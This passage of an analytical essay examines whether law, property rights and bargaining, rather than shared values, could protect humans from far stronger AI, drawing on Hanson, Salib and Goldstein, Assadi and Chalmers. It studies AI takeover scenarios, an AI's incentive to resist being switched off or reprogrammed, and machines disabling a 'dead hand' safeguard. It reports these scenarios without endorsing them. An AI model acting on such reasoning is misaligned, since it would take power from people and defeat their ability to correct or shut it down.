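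Some people would also refuse to merge. De Garis reports an argument that merger could prevent a conflict between people who want to build superintelligent machines and the Terrans, who oppose building them, because all humans would become such machines. He expected the Terrans to reject this and treat cyborgs as enemies, so the spread of cyborgs would bring war closer. His forecast that such a war would kill billions is weakly supported, since he made it by extending a graph of deaths in earlier wars. But his audiences usually divided about equally when he asked whether humanity should build godlike machines despite the risk, so it seems unlikely that everyone would volunteer to become one.

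### Human values in a very powerful mind

A mind with ordinary human values could still be dangerous if it became much stronger than everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who observes that humans frequently harm other species and have evolved to hurt one another. They also cite research suggesting that therapy can make psychopaths more dangerous, because it improves the social skills they use to manipulate people but not their motives. Most people are not psychopaths, but they have also never been in a position to ignore everyone else. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, while a mind a million times more capable than a human might not need anyone's cooperation.

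One advantage of merger is that people understand human failings better than those of an alien machine. They could enhance the most trustworthy candidates first, or enhance many people together so that no one got far ahead. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu recommend moral enhancement, which means using technology to give people better motives. This might work, but it is value design applied to humans. Anyone who attempted it would have to know which motives to strengthen and how to do so without damaging other motives, and designers of Friendly AI face much the same questions.

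### How competition could change values

Suppose that everyone who merges has good values and uses their new abilities responsibly. Competition could still produce a population with very different values.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Bostrom's version of this worry, in which people hand over some of their mental skills to external modules that are not conscious. Each module makes its user more effective, so people who adopt many of them outcompete uploads who do not. Eventually the successful minds have handed over so much that they no longer experience anything, though they might go on working and trading as before. A person could avoid this by keeping the parts of their mind they cared about, but would then have to compete with people who had replaced those parts with something faster.

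Joining minds could have a similar effect. Sotala and a colleague had earlier considered linking several brains the way the two halves of an ordinary brain are linked. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that if joined minds had a large advantage, most humans might eventually stop being distinct people in any real sense.

Copying can change the values of a population of uploads without changing the values of any individual upload. Hanson argued in 1994 that employers would want to copy uploads who were good workers, and that at least some uploads would agree. Suppose only one upload in a population of a thousand is willing, and the number of willing uploads doubles each month. After ten months there are 1,024 willing uploads, about half the population. After twenty months they make up 99.9%, though the other 999 uploads still exist and have kept their original values.

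Hanson expected most uploads to become comfortable with being copied, and unconcerned about deletion as long as another copy remained. He also expected them to have little interest in raising children in the traditional way. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, thought there might be strong pressure towards copies that would sacrifice themselves for their group. Such uploads would not regard the loss of one copy as a death. They could profit by creating and deleting huge numbers of minds as conditions changed, so a world of short-lived copies might replace a somewhat less efficient world of long-lived ones.

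Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that pressure to copy minds would also come from nations, families and individuals, who could gain from copying themselves. An attacker could also take over the hardware running an upload and replace the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker, perhaps without anybody noticing. Laws could restrict copying and protect hardware, but a country that allowed unlimited copying might soon outgrow those that did not. Sotala and Yampolskiy also acknowledge that these effects might be less bad than they seem.

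### When value drift is a loss

Hanson regards much value drift as ordinary, and compares the conflict between humans and AI to the conflicts over values that older and younger generations have often had. Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that it might not matter if a civilisation of uploads enjoyed very different things from humans. Early alignment researchers did not want to preserve today's values unchanged either. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with the example of an AI that still had the values of 1800. A change in values is therefore not a loss merely because people today would find the results strange.

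Bostrom's unconscious economy would be a loss on almost any view, since nobody would be left to enjoy what it produced. It would also be a loss if love, humour, art and friendship disappeared because they no longer helped anyone compete, and nothing worthwhile replaced them. Hanson's comparison works better when something worthwhile does replace what is lost. Uploads who had no interest in children but cared deeply about their copies would have replaced one attachment with another. Indifference to deletion is harder to judge. People who think a person survives in any copy may see no harm in it, while people who think each copy is a separate person will see killing on an enormous scale.

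How the change happens also matters. People who turned against slavery could give reasons to those who still defended it, but copying spreads a value by multiplying the minds that hold it, whether or not anyone has a good reason to adopt it.

Each human generation also starts with much the same kind of brain, which limits how far values can move. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that most members of cults eventually leave, and that large-scale social engineering often meets widespread resistance even in dictatorships. Uploads could remove that limit by editing the brain itself. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, but a less consistent person might accept a hundred small edits, each of which seemed harmless after the one before. Shulman suggested that uploads could try changes on copies and restore the original if a change went badly. Somebody would still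 have to judge whether it had gone badly, and the edited copy might disagree with the original.

For people who have not merged, the most important question is whether minds much stronger than theirs continue to care about them. If those minds' values drifted so that they stopped caring, the result would be a disaster for people who had not merged, even if the stronger minds led rich and happy lives.

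### The January 2026 discussion

Yudkowsky discussed some of these questions with three old acquaintances, the futurist Natasha Vita-More, the philosopher Max More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, on 9 January 2026 at an online event connected with the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. All four had been active on the Extropians mailing list around the turn of the century. Kurzweil opened the event, according to its organiser, the Human+ AI Project. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a self-described member of the transhumanist camp, includes only one point from his commentary, that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science can prove it. This might make people readier to count machines as "us", but it would not change the machines' values.

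Vita-More favoured merging with AI over fearing it, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording. She also wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences of machines. Mindplex describes merging as a fallback if people cannot align powerful AI, because they may then be safer improving their own brains and evolving alongside it. Yudkowsky was sceptical. He objected to any superintelligence built as a black box, whose workings its makers cannot see, and said Friendly AI had originally meant building a clean design from scratch. A person who merged with a black box would still not know what it would do.

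Yudkowsky was more hopeful about making humans smarter without that kind of AI. Stellar Moments quotes him saying that "a lot of humans start out friendly" and that people can tell whether an attempt to make humans smarter has worked. He did not think anyone could learn as much from a young AI that said the right things. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could modify one member of the group, observe the results, and proceed carefully towards superintelligence, or at least far enough to solve the alignment problem. Sandberg also supported brain emulation, which he expected to preserve human quirks and values at least initially.

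Sandberg was less worried about losing control of values later. He argued that natural selection had favoured only reproduction, yet it "totally lost control" of humans, who came to care about much else, and that AI might likewise produce successors with richer lives than anyone intended. Yudkowsky replied that nature is "wonderful but also pretty horrifying" and did not want to bet on a blind process. Sandberg's example shows that unplanned change can create things worth valuing. But humans benefited from that change, and people who had not merged would be in the position of the species that humans displaced.

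Vita-More offered the others a friendlier example of living with disagreement. "We're all good people," she told them, adding that they had known each other for decades and were still not aligned. This is a fair point about four people of roughly equal power, but it is less reassuring about merger. Even good people with human values may want incompatible things, and one of them might become a million times more capable than the rest. Yudkowsky's hundred uploads are meant to prevent this by watching one another. They could only do that while the unmodified uploads still understood the one they had changed, and while no group of less cautious uploads was racing ahead of them.

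## Hanson's case for law over values

Robin Hanson thought that humans and machines could live together without agreeing on values. People already live among neighbours who want very different things, and he thought they manage it mostly through law. He argued this in a short blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", in October 2009, a few days after the Singularity Summit in New York.

That week Hanson had asked his undergraduate students in law and economics what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted weak, low-status robots that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked how they would treat him if he became a robot, they said he should lose his human privileges. Hanson was glad that the experts at the workshop after the Summit were more generous. Most would accept robots with vast abilities and high status if their values were right.

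### Choosing a country

Hanson started with someone who has to leave their country and choose another. This person would want a place with people they knew and liked, employers who valued their skills, cheap goods of the kind they enjoyed, and little danger of being robbed or killed. They would be unlikely to look for a place where everyone else is short, sickly and stupid, and they probably wouldn't choose by comparing countries' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll of people's beliefs.

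He then considered which immigrants a country should want, and gave much the same answer. Natives gain from capable, law-abiding newcomers they can do business with. The newcomers' values matter in a few ways. Immigrants who can vote might overturn the laws that natives depend on, and very unhappy immigrants might revolt. Newcomers who love hiking will crowd the trails, while those who share the natives' taste in food will lead shops to stock more of it. Some natives also care what other people value. But Hanson expected all this to matter less than whether the newcomers were productive and kept the peace.

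Hanson claimed that people praise wild animals but don't really like them, because animals obey no law and make poor business partners. The example is less comforting than he seems to have intended, because animals cannot take part in human law and have often fared badly under it. Humans might one day be too slow or too simple to take part in laws that machines wrote for one another.

When Hanson applied this reasoning to robots, he separated an early era from a later one. In the early era, robots are not vastly more capable than people, and humans still have skills to sell. He argued that humans should then want the most capable robots they can get, since a capable partner has more to offer, so long as both sides accept some law that settles disputes well enough to prevent robbery and revolt. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, humans needn't care much what robots want.

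In the later era, robots are vastly more capable and humans have little to sell. Hanson compared this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees care less about whether the locals need their skills, but they still want low prices and safe property. Humans would live on what they owned, and he thought the robots' world would be rich enough for them to afford a comfortable but not central place in it.

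Humans would depend much more on the law once they had no skills left to trade. A robot that killed a human would then no longer lose a trading partner, only whatever other robots took from it as punishment. People who retire abroad are also better off than Hanson's humans, because they can check how a country has treated foreigners' savings before they move, and can leave if the government changes.

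Hanson thought, in a point he mentions almost in passing, that humans could do well for a very long time if robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves. A law that protected only humans would only burden the robots, who could repeal it without harming themselves. They would find it harder to give up a law that also decides which robot owns which power station.

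The condition also helps the scheme pass the design test, because robots that need the law for their own affairs have a reason to obey it without anyone designing them to. If engineers had to build in respect for the law, they could presumably build in other good values too, and Hanson's advice would only be about which value to design first.

### Robots as foreigners

Chalmers argued in his 2010 paper that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster, even if it had no wish to harm people. He did not expect humans to survive if an AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about them. Hanson replied that April in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He thought Chalmers was too preoccupied with what foreigners value, and he could find only three reasons to fear robots, all of which also apply to human foreigners.

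Hanson attributed people's fear of robots partly to an inherited fear of strangers. Early humans could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them, so it was probably safest to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. Hanson thought this explained the fear of robots but did not justify it, because humans have since developed trade, contracts, laws and treaties that work between people who have little in common. Each side needs to know what behaviour to expect from the other and to speak a language the other can translate, but they don't need to share values beyond that.

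People may also fear that others will become richer and outbid them. A century ago, someone who loved working with horses could foresee that cars would lower their wages. Hanson noted that the horses did far worse, since most were no longer worth the cost of keeping. Absolute income matters for most purposes, but relative income decides who gets a house with a view of the sea. Similar values can be worse than different ones in this case, since rich newcomers who prefer mountains will leave more of the coast to everyone else.

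Hanson took the remaining fear, of war and theft, more seriously. He observed that both had become much rarer over the last few centuries as people learned to coordinate on a larger scale. He attributed this to better ways of making commitments and monitoring important actions, and said it had required little empathy between distant strangers. He wanted people to focus on improving these methods.

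Hanson disagrees with early alignment researchers about how far an AI's values determine its treatment of humans. A paperclip maximiser has a use for the metal in somebody's car. It can buy the car, leaving the owner with money to spend on something else, or steal it. The machine's values explain why it would seek the metal, but don't determine whether it would buy or steal the car. Chalmers was right that a machine that is neutral about humans will not look after them, but Hanson argues that most people stay alive without anybody powerful caring about them in particular.

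Hanson also asked for a reason to fear robots more than other foreigners. One obvious reason is that the difference in ability between humans and superintelligent machines could be far greater than between any two nations, and nations refrain from robbing each other in large part because the victim can fight back. His example of the horses illustrates this danger, though he would say that they starved because they owned nothing. He thought modest savings and secure property rights could keep a person's descendants alive however rich others became.

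Readers took Hanson to mean that robots were harmless or that their values made no difference, so a few days later he clarified that he meant neither. He thought that worrying about how far robots' values differ overall from human ones distracts people from more useful precautions. He recommended that humans and robots live mixed together, so that many natural alliances include both. For example, a law that stopped humans from owning shares would hurt a firm with human shareholders and robot managers, so the managers might oppose it. He also recommended that both groups use the same institutions for disputes within each group as for disputes between them.

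### Robots as the next generation

In a longer journal reply to Chalmers in 2012, Hanson compared superintelligent machines to children. The human population doubled about every hundred thousand years under foraging and about every thousand years under farming. The industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years, and another acceleration of that size would bring doublings every few months or less. Hanson argued that if such trends merely continue, civilisation will reach the superintelligence Chalmers described within a few centuries, and people will have the usual trouble with descendants who are more capable and have different values.

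The old have always had little power to bargain with the young, and Hanson accepted that a new generation could, in the extreme, exterminate an old one. Empathy for relatives has prevented some of this, though people have killed infants and the elderly when food was very short. In modern economies, people save in middle age and later collect from strangers, who usually pay what they promised, although crime, fraud, taxes and inflation take some of it.

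In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a summary on his blog, Hanson therefore recommended strong legal enforcement of two kinds of contract. Retirement contracts let people save for their own later years. Bequest contracts let them pay younger generations to keep up particular loyalties, for example to a religion or to the memory of their ancestors. Interest makes such payments cheap, since $1,000 set aside today at 5% a year becomes about $131,500 in a century. Hanson expected descendants to hesitate before breaking these contracts, because much of their own society would depend on contract enforcement and might break down without it.

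Chalmers had described a more ambitious ideal, in which people could prove that an AI and every system it created would always have benign values. Hanson answered that even attempting such a proof would require very strict controls, since no descendant could be free to develop values its ancestors disliked. He admitted that contracts might not work in every scenario but called them "far easier, safer and more workable".

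That seems right about the difficulty, but Chalmers wanted a guarantee, while Hanson was content with good odds. Hanson's bequest contracts also have less history behind them than his retirement contracts. He conceded that the law enforces few bequests of this kind, because people dislike letting "dead hands" control later generations. It is also easier to pay descendants to act a certain way than to pay them to believe in what they are doing. A descendant might hold the yearly ceremony for its ancestors while thinking them fools. This would disappoint the ancestors, but it would be enough to keep them safe, which is what a substitute for Friendly AI has to do.

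One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that machines could do great harm lawfully. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They could offer to pay for the oxygen of everyone then alive and charge newcomers the market price. The reader asked on what basis 10 billion humans could object, and added that hyperinflation would wipe out old savings. Human immigrants would never vote for this, since they need oxygen too. Hanson had already listed voting as a reason to care what immigrants value, so "law-abiding" has to mean more than obeying whatever law is in force.

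Hanson also used the comparison with children against Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, who feared machines so capable that humans would have nothing to offer them in a negotiation. In his reply, which a LessWrong member later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he quoted their warning with "descendants" in place of "machines". He thought the warning worked equally well that way because the problem comes from the speed of change. In his view, when abilities and values change faster and people live at least as long as before, they have to share the world with stronger and stranger descendants than their ancestors did.

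Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AI with a transparent design and clearly defined goals, and wanted progress to slow until someone knew how to build it. Hanson called people with such plans "value totalitarians", by analogy with rulers who give up economic growth to keep political control. He pointed out that the plan works only if transparent AI is an early and efficient kind of AI. Either every team must also adopt good values, or the first team to succeed must adopt them and then stop the others. He doubted that this was feasible and was wary of how much power anyone would need to attempt it, but he still thought it was worth considering.

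The member who reposted Hanson's comment replied that a computer virus can also be called a descendant, but nobody would conclude that viruses should have the freedom people give their children, so someone has to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. The member also argued that engineers can't avoid influencing what an AI values. If they build an unfriendly AI because it is easier, they have shaped its values just as much as if they had built a friendly one. This is a good answer to the charge of brainwashing, but it doesn't address Hanson's worry about concentrated power.

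Workers also have a reason to support the old, because they expect to be old themselves one day. Machines would have no such reason to support humans, since they would not expect to become human. But they might expect newer machines to overtake them, which would give them some interest in a law that protects the obsolete.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

A hypothetical retirement example shows why Hanson was not much troubled that machines would own most of the world. Suppose capital earns 30% a year after inflation. Machines reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 30% a year. Humans spend 3% of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest of the return, so their wealth grows by 27%. After n years, the ratio of human to machine wealth is its starting value multiplied by (1.27/1.30)ⁿ.

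| Years | Growth of human wealth | Growth of machine wealth | Human–machine ratio, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11-fold | 14-fold | 79% |
| 25 | 390-fold | 710-fold | 56% |
| 50 | 155,000-fold | 498,000-fold | 31% |

Someone who starts with $100,000 spends only $3,000 in the first year, and so needs other income at first. After ten years they have about $1.1 million and spend about $33,000 a year. After fifty they have $15.5 billion and spend about $465 million a year. If humans and machines began with equal wealth, the human share has by then fallen from half to just under a quarter. A person who spent the whole 30% return each year would live on $30,000 a year indefinitely. Their share of the economy would shrink toward zero, but they would never become poorer.

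A 30% annual return doubles money every 2.6 years, which is fast by present standards. But Hanson wrote in *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) that the economy may eventually double every few months or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes this passage.

The assumption that machines reinvest everything also fits Hanson's views. In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), he argued that investment funds that never paid anything out would come to dominate the economy if the law allowed them to. He said humans neglect the future partly because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, while a fund has no such reason to be impatient. Interest rates would fall until they equalled the growth rate. In the example, growth also approaches the 30% return as machines come to own nearly everything, and anyone who spends part of their return keeps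 falling behind. Hanson said that people cannot use a will to set up a foundation that only reinvests, because lawmakers did not want the dead to rule the living. Humans might want a similar rule for machines.

If the price of seaside land rises as fast as machine wealth, however, human fortunes will buy only 31% as much of it after fifty years. People who start with no savings also gain nothing from a high return. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson wrote that almost no one today owns AIs or the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need. He proposed insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. He preferred this to a basic income funded by local taxes on AI, because the new wealth might be concentrated in a few places.

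The example also assumes that machines honour human claims every year. If there were a 2% chance each year that they stopped, the claims would have about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, and no rate of return would make up for losing them.

### Hanson's later versions

In 2022, Hanson was still comparing fears of AI with fears of immigrants and of rebellious youth (*Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*). Speaking to Hanania the next year, he repeated the comparison with retiring abroad, but he now wanted AIs that people had "designed and habituated" to fit into a system of social rules. This is a concession, because it makes obedience to the law partly a designed value.

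The Quillette essay goes further in that direction. Hanson expected many competing organisations to supply AIs under ordinary capitalist law, and he thought these organisations and their customers would roughly choose the AIs' values. He expected them to test AIs in unusual situations, especially for deception, because mistakes would mostly hurt them. Where outsiders might suffer more than the makers, he suggested extending liability law and perhaps requiring insurance. This has much in common with Kurzweil's argument about markets, and it makes value design part of ordinary product development. The 2009 post gives no sign that Hanson relied on value design.

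In a mild revolution, AIs would seize only their own freedom. Hanson thought humans could bear the loss, because AIs are easy to copy and competition would keep their wages near subsistence, so owning them would not be worth very much. He advised against enslaving any AI that might resent it. In a "grabbier" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies would take other assets too, and most humans might die. Hanson did not rule this out, but wrote that any group that thinks it has enough force for the moment could try it, and that working adults could do the same to today's retirees.

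Hanson denied that kindness is the main thing that restrains people. Economists, he wrote, give more weight to legal punishment and social disapproval. People who start a revolution must also fear that it will make the next one easier and that they will be its victims. AIs without human altruism could have the same fear. Hanson put less weight on a further argument, that AIs would think roughly like humans anyway because they have to fit into jobs that humans designed for each other.

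Hanson still didn't treat intelligence itself as the danger. Economists have studied how employees and managers take advantage of owners who can't see what they are doing, and call the gains "agency rents". Hanson expected AIs to collect such rents when they did work that their owners couldn't follow. But he told Hanania that intelligence is not among the factors known to make agents harder to control, and that most people would rather hire a clever butler than a stupid one. That may be true of butlers because even a very clever one is only somewhat cleverer than the employer, but economists have had no chance to study an agent a million times more capable than its owner.

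When Hanania asked for the probability that Yudkowsky was completely right about a sudden catastrophe, Hanson put it at "less than 1%". He also said that ChatGPT was not close to doing most of what a human mind can do, and he expected a similar burst of excitement thirty years later. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast suggested. But his argument about law does not depend on the forecast, because it also covers the later era.

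Hanson told Hanania that if the world stays competitive, the winners in the long run will be artificial descendants whose values probably differ from those of people today. In Quillette he accepted that humans might live comfortably but no longer run their civilisation. He noted that many critics find this unacceptable, even if the AIs earned their position under the rules that now decide which humans are in charge.

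Other writers have since argued that legal rights would give AIs more reason to uphold the law. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, proposes letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that they and humans can profit from many small deals instead of trying to destroy each other. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that own property would come to rely on the property system, and would not rob or kill humans because doing so would undermine it.

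## Whether stronger machines would keep the law

Hanson's scheme works only if machines far stronger than humans obey a law that protects humans. Strong people and countries obey the law because they fear punishment, because they depend on partners who would stop dealing with a thief, or because they want to obey and never seriously consider stealing. Most people have a mixture of these motives, and society rarely needs to find out which one keeps a given person honest. Which motive a machine has would matter, because growing strength weakens some of them much more than others.

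Fear of punishment may do little to deter machines even before they become very strong. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an AI that is about as capable as a human and has somewhat different goals from its owner. The law treats the AI as property, and an owner would prefer to replace an AI that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore expects to be switched off or reprogrammed even if it commits no crime, so the threat of punishment gives it hardly any extra reason to obey the law. Humans know that the AI has a reason to resist, so they have more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

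Salib and Goldstein point out that a contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. They therefore propose small deals that courts can enforce, such as a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. The value of billions of future trades could then make peace the better choice for both sides. But they accept that once humans have nothing machines want, a machine's best strategy would again be to seize what humans own. Hanson's later era, in which humans live off their property as if retired, comes close to that situation, so he needs a reason for machines to respect the property of people whose work they no longer need.

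### A law that leaves humans out

His best answer is that machines that robbed humans would weaken the law that protects their own property. Guive Assadi gives a fuller version in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other forty-nine American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. He compares this with Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops without compensation. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years.

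On this view, even a paperclip maximiser might keep the law. Owning everything would let it make the most paperclips, but revolutions are risky, and it can instead work, invest and spend its money on paperclips. The argument passes the design test and also seems to pass the strength test, because the other machines that restrain each machine grow stronger too.

The obvious reply is that machines could agree on a law that protects only machines. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a machine that robs humans to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen, which nobody sees as a sign that he would steal from his neighbours. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge each other's honesty by how they treat humans. Or they could jointly build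 another AI that they all trust. Humans could not join such an arrangement, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. One can predict, without knowing when or how, that the city's human residents will end up in charge.

Assadi doubts that machines could easily switch to a machines-only law, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party to a jointly built AI might hide a flaw in it. He also expects AIs to work alongside humans in organisations and to quarrel with one another, so they might not all take the same side. He adds that a man selling ice cream on the beach is safe from Amazon, even though Amazon is vastly better at coordination.

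That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller. Assadi's own example of the Cherokees is harder to reconcile with his argument. The United States took their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi calls this a mistake that harmed the United States, since it made other tribes less willing to believe American offers and worsened the Indian Wars. But that harm came from the people who had reason to fear the same treatment. White settlers had little reason to doubt their own title deeds, and the American economy went on growing. Assadi thinks the clearest case of colonists gaining by taking everything was Tasmania, where they met a small population with very simple technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that humans are in most danger if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs appears suddenly, and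 he concedes that his argument fails if a single AI outgrows everyone else.

Much therefore depends on where machines can draw the line between those who have property rights and those who don't. Every machine that expects newer ones to overtake it would worry about a rule that the weak have no property, but no machine need worry about a rule that humans have none. This supports Hanson's advice to mix humans and machines, because uploads, partly merged people and firms with human shareholders would all make a rule against humans harder to apply. If an upload keeps its house, perhaps its biological sister should keep hers. But mixing would not make exclusion impossible, and very capable machines might sort out complicated cases without much trouble, as tax lawyers do now.

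### What humans could keep by agreement

Even if machines had no other reason to respect human property, they might leave humans something in order to avoid the cost of a fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model from political science to this problem. Two sides are in dispute over a total of 1. The machines would win a war with probability p and take everything, but the war would cost them c, measured as a share of the total. War is then worth p − c to them on average, and they should accept any agreement that gives them at least that much. Humans can keep at most what is left:

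1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c

If machines have a 95% chance of winning a war and would lose 10% by fighting it, humans can keep up to 15%. Five points come from the chance that humans would win, and ten from the machines' losses in the war. If machines have a 99% chance of winning and would lose 1% by fighting, humans can keep up to 2%.

| Machines' chance of winning | Most humans can keep if war costs 1% | Most humans can keep if war costs 10% |
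|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 20% |
| 95% | 6% | 15% |
| 99% | 2% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fraction d of the total, so it is worth p(1 − d) to the machines. This barely changes the results, from 15% to 14.5% and from 2% to 1.99%. By the same reasoning, the least that humans should accept is (1 − p)(1 − d), which is 4.5% in the first case and just under 1% in the second. An agreement could fall anywhere between the two limits, and the machines would probably be the better negotiators.

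Once machines are almost certain to win a war, the share humans keep depends mostly on c, the machines' losses from fighting it. Hanson's argument about property bears on the size of c. If robbing humans made machines stop trusting one another, c would be large and might stay large however strong the machines became, but it would be close to zero if they could easily adopt a law that covered only machines. Salib and Goldstein mention a cruder way to raise c, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the machines value if they ever took over. It would work only until the machines learned to disable it, and people might set it off by accident.

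Whether 2% would be enough depends partly on how fast the economy grows. Humans own everything today, so 2% of an economy fifty times as large would be worth as much as all they own now. Growing that much would take about 85 years if the economy doubled every fifteen years, but under two years if it doubled every few months, which Hanson thinks possible. Land does not grow with the economy, however. Two per cent of the Earth's land is roughly the area of India, much less than the tenth of all land that people now use for crops. On the other hand, the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If machines can use the rest of the solar system, the whole Earth might be far less than 2% of the total, and humans could keep it with a small share. The share would also belong to humans as a group, and the model doesn't cover how they would divide it.

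The 2% figure is not a minimum either. Goldstein built his argument for AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks such models do not apply to dramatically stronger machines, just as they do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the cost of conflict shrinks as the gap in power grows. As the AIs' chance of winning (p) approaches 1 and the cost of conflict (c) approaches 0, the share that humans can keep approaches zero. Against much stronger machines, humans would therefore need some protection other than bargaining on strength alone.

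### Promises and shifts in power

An agreement that suits both sides today may not suit the machines in ten years. Suppose that humans and machines divide a total each year, and that in the first year each side has an even chance of winning a war that would permanently destroy a tenth of that total and leave the rest to the winner. After that year, the machines become so much stronger that they can limit humans to 2% a year, whatever they promised earlier. If humans fight at once, they can expect an average of 45% a year, or 4.5 times the annual total over ten years. If they make peace, they can get at most everything in the first year and 2% in each of the other nine, or 1.18 times the annual total. No offer from the machines can make peace better for humans than war unless something will force the machines to keep their promises.

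Goldstein calls an attack for this reason a preventive war, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The rising side can foresee the attack and may strike first. He expects AI to cause unusually large shifts in power, because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. He cites the political scientist James Fearon's finding that rational parties can often bargain through gradual shifts but have more trouble with sudden ones. Some agreements would themselves shift power. Machines would become weaker by letting humans keep an off-switch, and stronger if humans let them improve themselves. It is hard to find a compromise on either question that both sides would still accept afterwards.

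The two sides might also disagree about who would win. If each thought it had a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the total, each would demand at least 81% of the original total, and no division could satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because people find AI abilities hard to measure and many may assume that AIs will always be docile.

Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI, limits on how fast it improves, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. He wants a world in which AIs have incentives to cooperate "regardless of their particular goals", which is close to what Hanson wants. But some of Goldstein's remedies go further. He would also design AIs to resemble humans and to analyse evidence in similar ways, which is at least close to designing their values. A limit on AI progress would need a strong authority to enforce it, and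 Hanson was wary of giving anyone that much power.

Hanson could answer that workers mostly keep their promises to retirees, despite a similar shift in power, because the workers rely on the same contracts and courts. This is a fair answer to the problem of promises if machines cannot separate their own contracts from human ones, but it gives humans very little reassurance if machines can.

### Chalmers and Hanson on generations

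In a reply to Hanson and his other commentators, Chalmers argued that the comparison with generations fails because machines could be so much more powerful than humans. Humans might have too little to offer to make up for what the machines could gain by ignoring them, and the machines might have little reason to respect a human legal system. He argued that both problems depend heavily on what the machines value. Even human societies, which have similar motives, have often failed to respect one another's laws when one invaded another's land. If the machines' motives are unlike human ones, evidence about human behavior may not apply to them at all. He concluded that people who take Hanson's approach still need to keep machine values within "an appropriate range". This requirement is weaker than Friendly AI, since the range might include many machines with no special concern for humans.

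Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, replied that Chalmers was implicitly assuming a sudden takeoff. If history instead merely speeds up, so that the next 300 years contain as much change as the last 100,000, Hanson argued, each generation would still overlap with the next and have roughly comparable power. He wrote that people separated by many generations have always differed enormously in power, but neighbouring generations could manage their conflicts, and shared values "mattered much less". He imagined a world where growth had stayed slow but people could preserve brains in plastic, and a tiny fraction of each generation would wake up during the next thousand generations. He asked whether this would suddenly make it crucial that no future generation had the wrong values. He conceded that the usual methods seem insufficient against a single machine that unexpectedly takes over the world.

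Hanson is right that a gap between distant generations need not cause a fight between neighbouring ones. But humans who do not merge would live alongside machines many generations removed from them, whereas most of their ancestors died before meeting such distant descendants. The people revived after being preserved in plastic would probably do well in a kind society. In an unkind one, they would depend on whether the law still recognised very old claims. A machine that wants its successors to honour its claims has some reason to honour older ones, including those of the first humans. But it could also decide to honour only claims dating from the first machines onward, which would protect its own claims and exclude older human ones.

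The historical evidence also doesn't show whether shared values mattered less than comparable power. Parents in every generation raised their children, usually loved them, and passed on much of what they believed. Comparable power and similar values have nearly always occurred together, so it is difficult to tell which one kept the peace.

### Who would enforce the law

Sotala and Yampolskiy object to integration because they think that, in the long run, only powerful machines with the right values could enforce the law. They add that the rewards and punishments society uses to reinforce the values it teaches might not work on a machine much stronger than the people offering them. Hans Moravec's legal proposal, which they describe in the same survey, itself depends on design, since he wanted laws requiring AIs to be programmed to be safe and subservient to human wishes.

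Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection seems too strong as a claim about law in general. Policing depends more on officers' wages and supervision than on their love of the law, and countries sometimes keep the peace because each would resist any neighbour that grew too powerful. Machines with very different goals might police one another for similar reasons, even if no designer had made them trustworthy.

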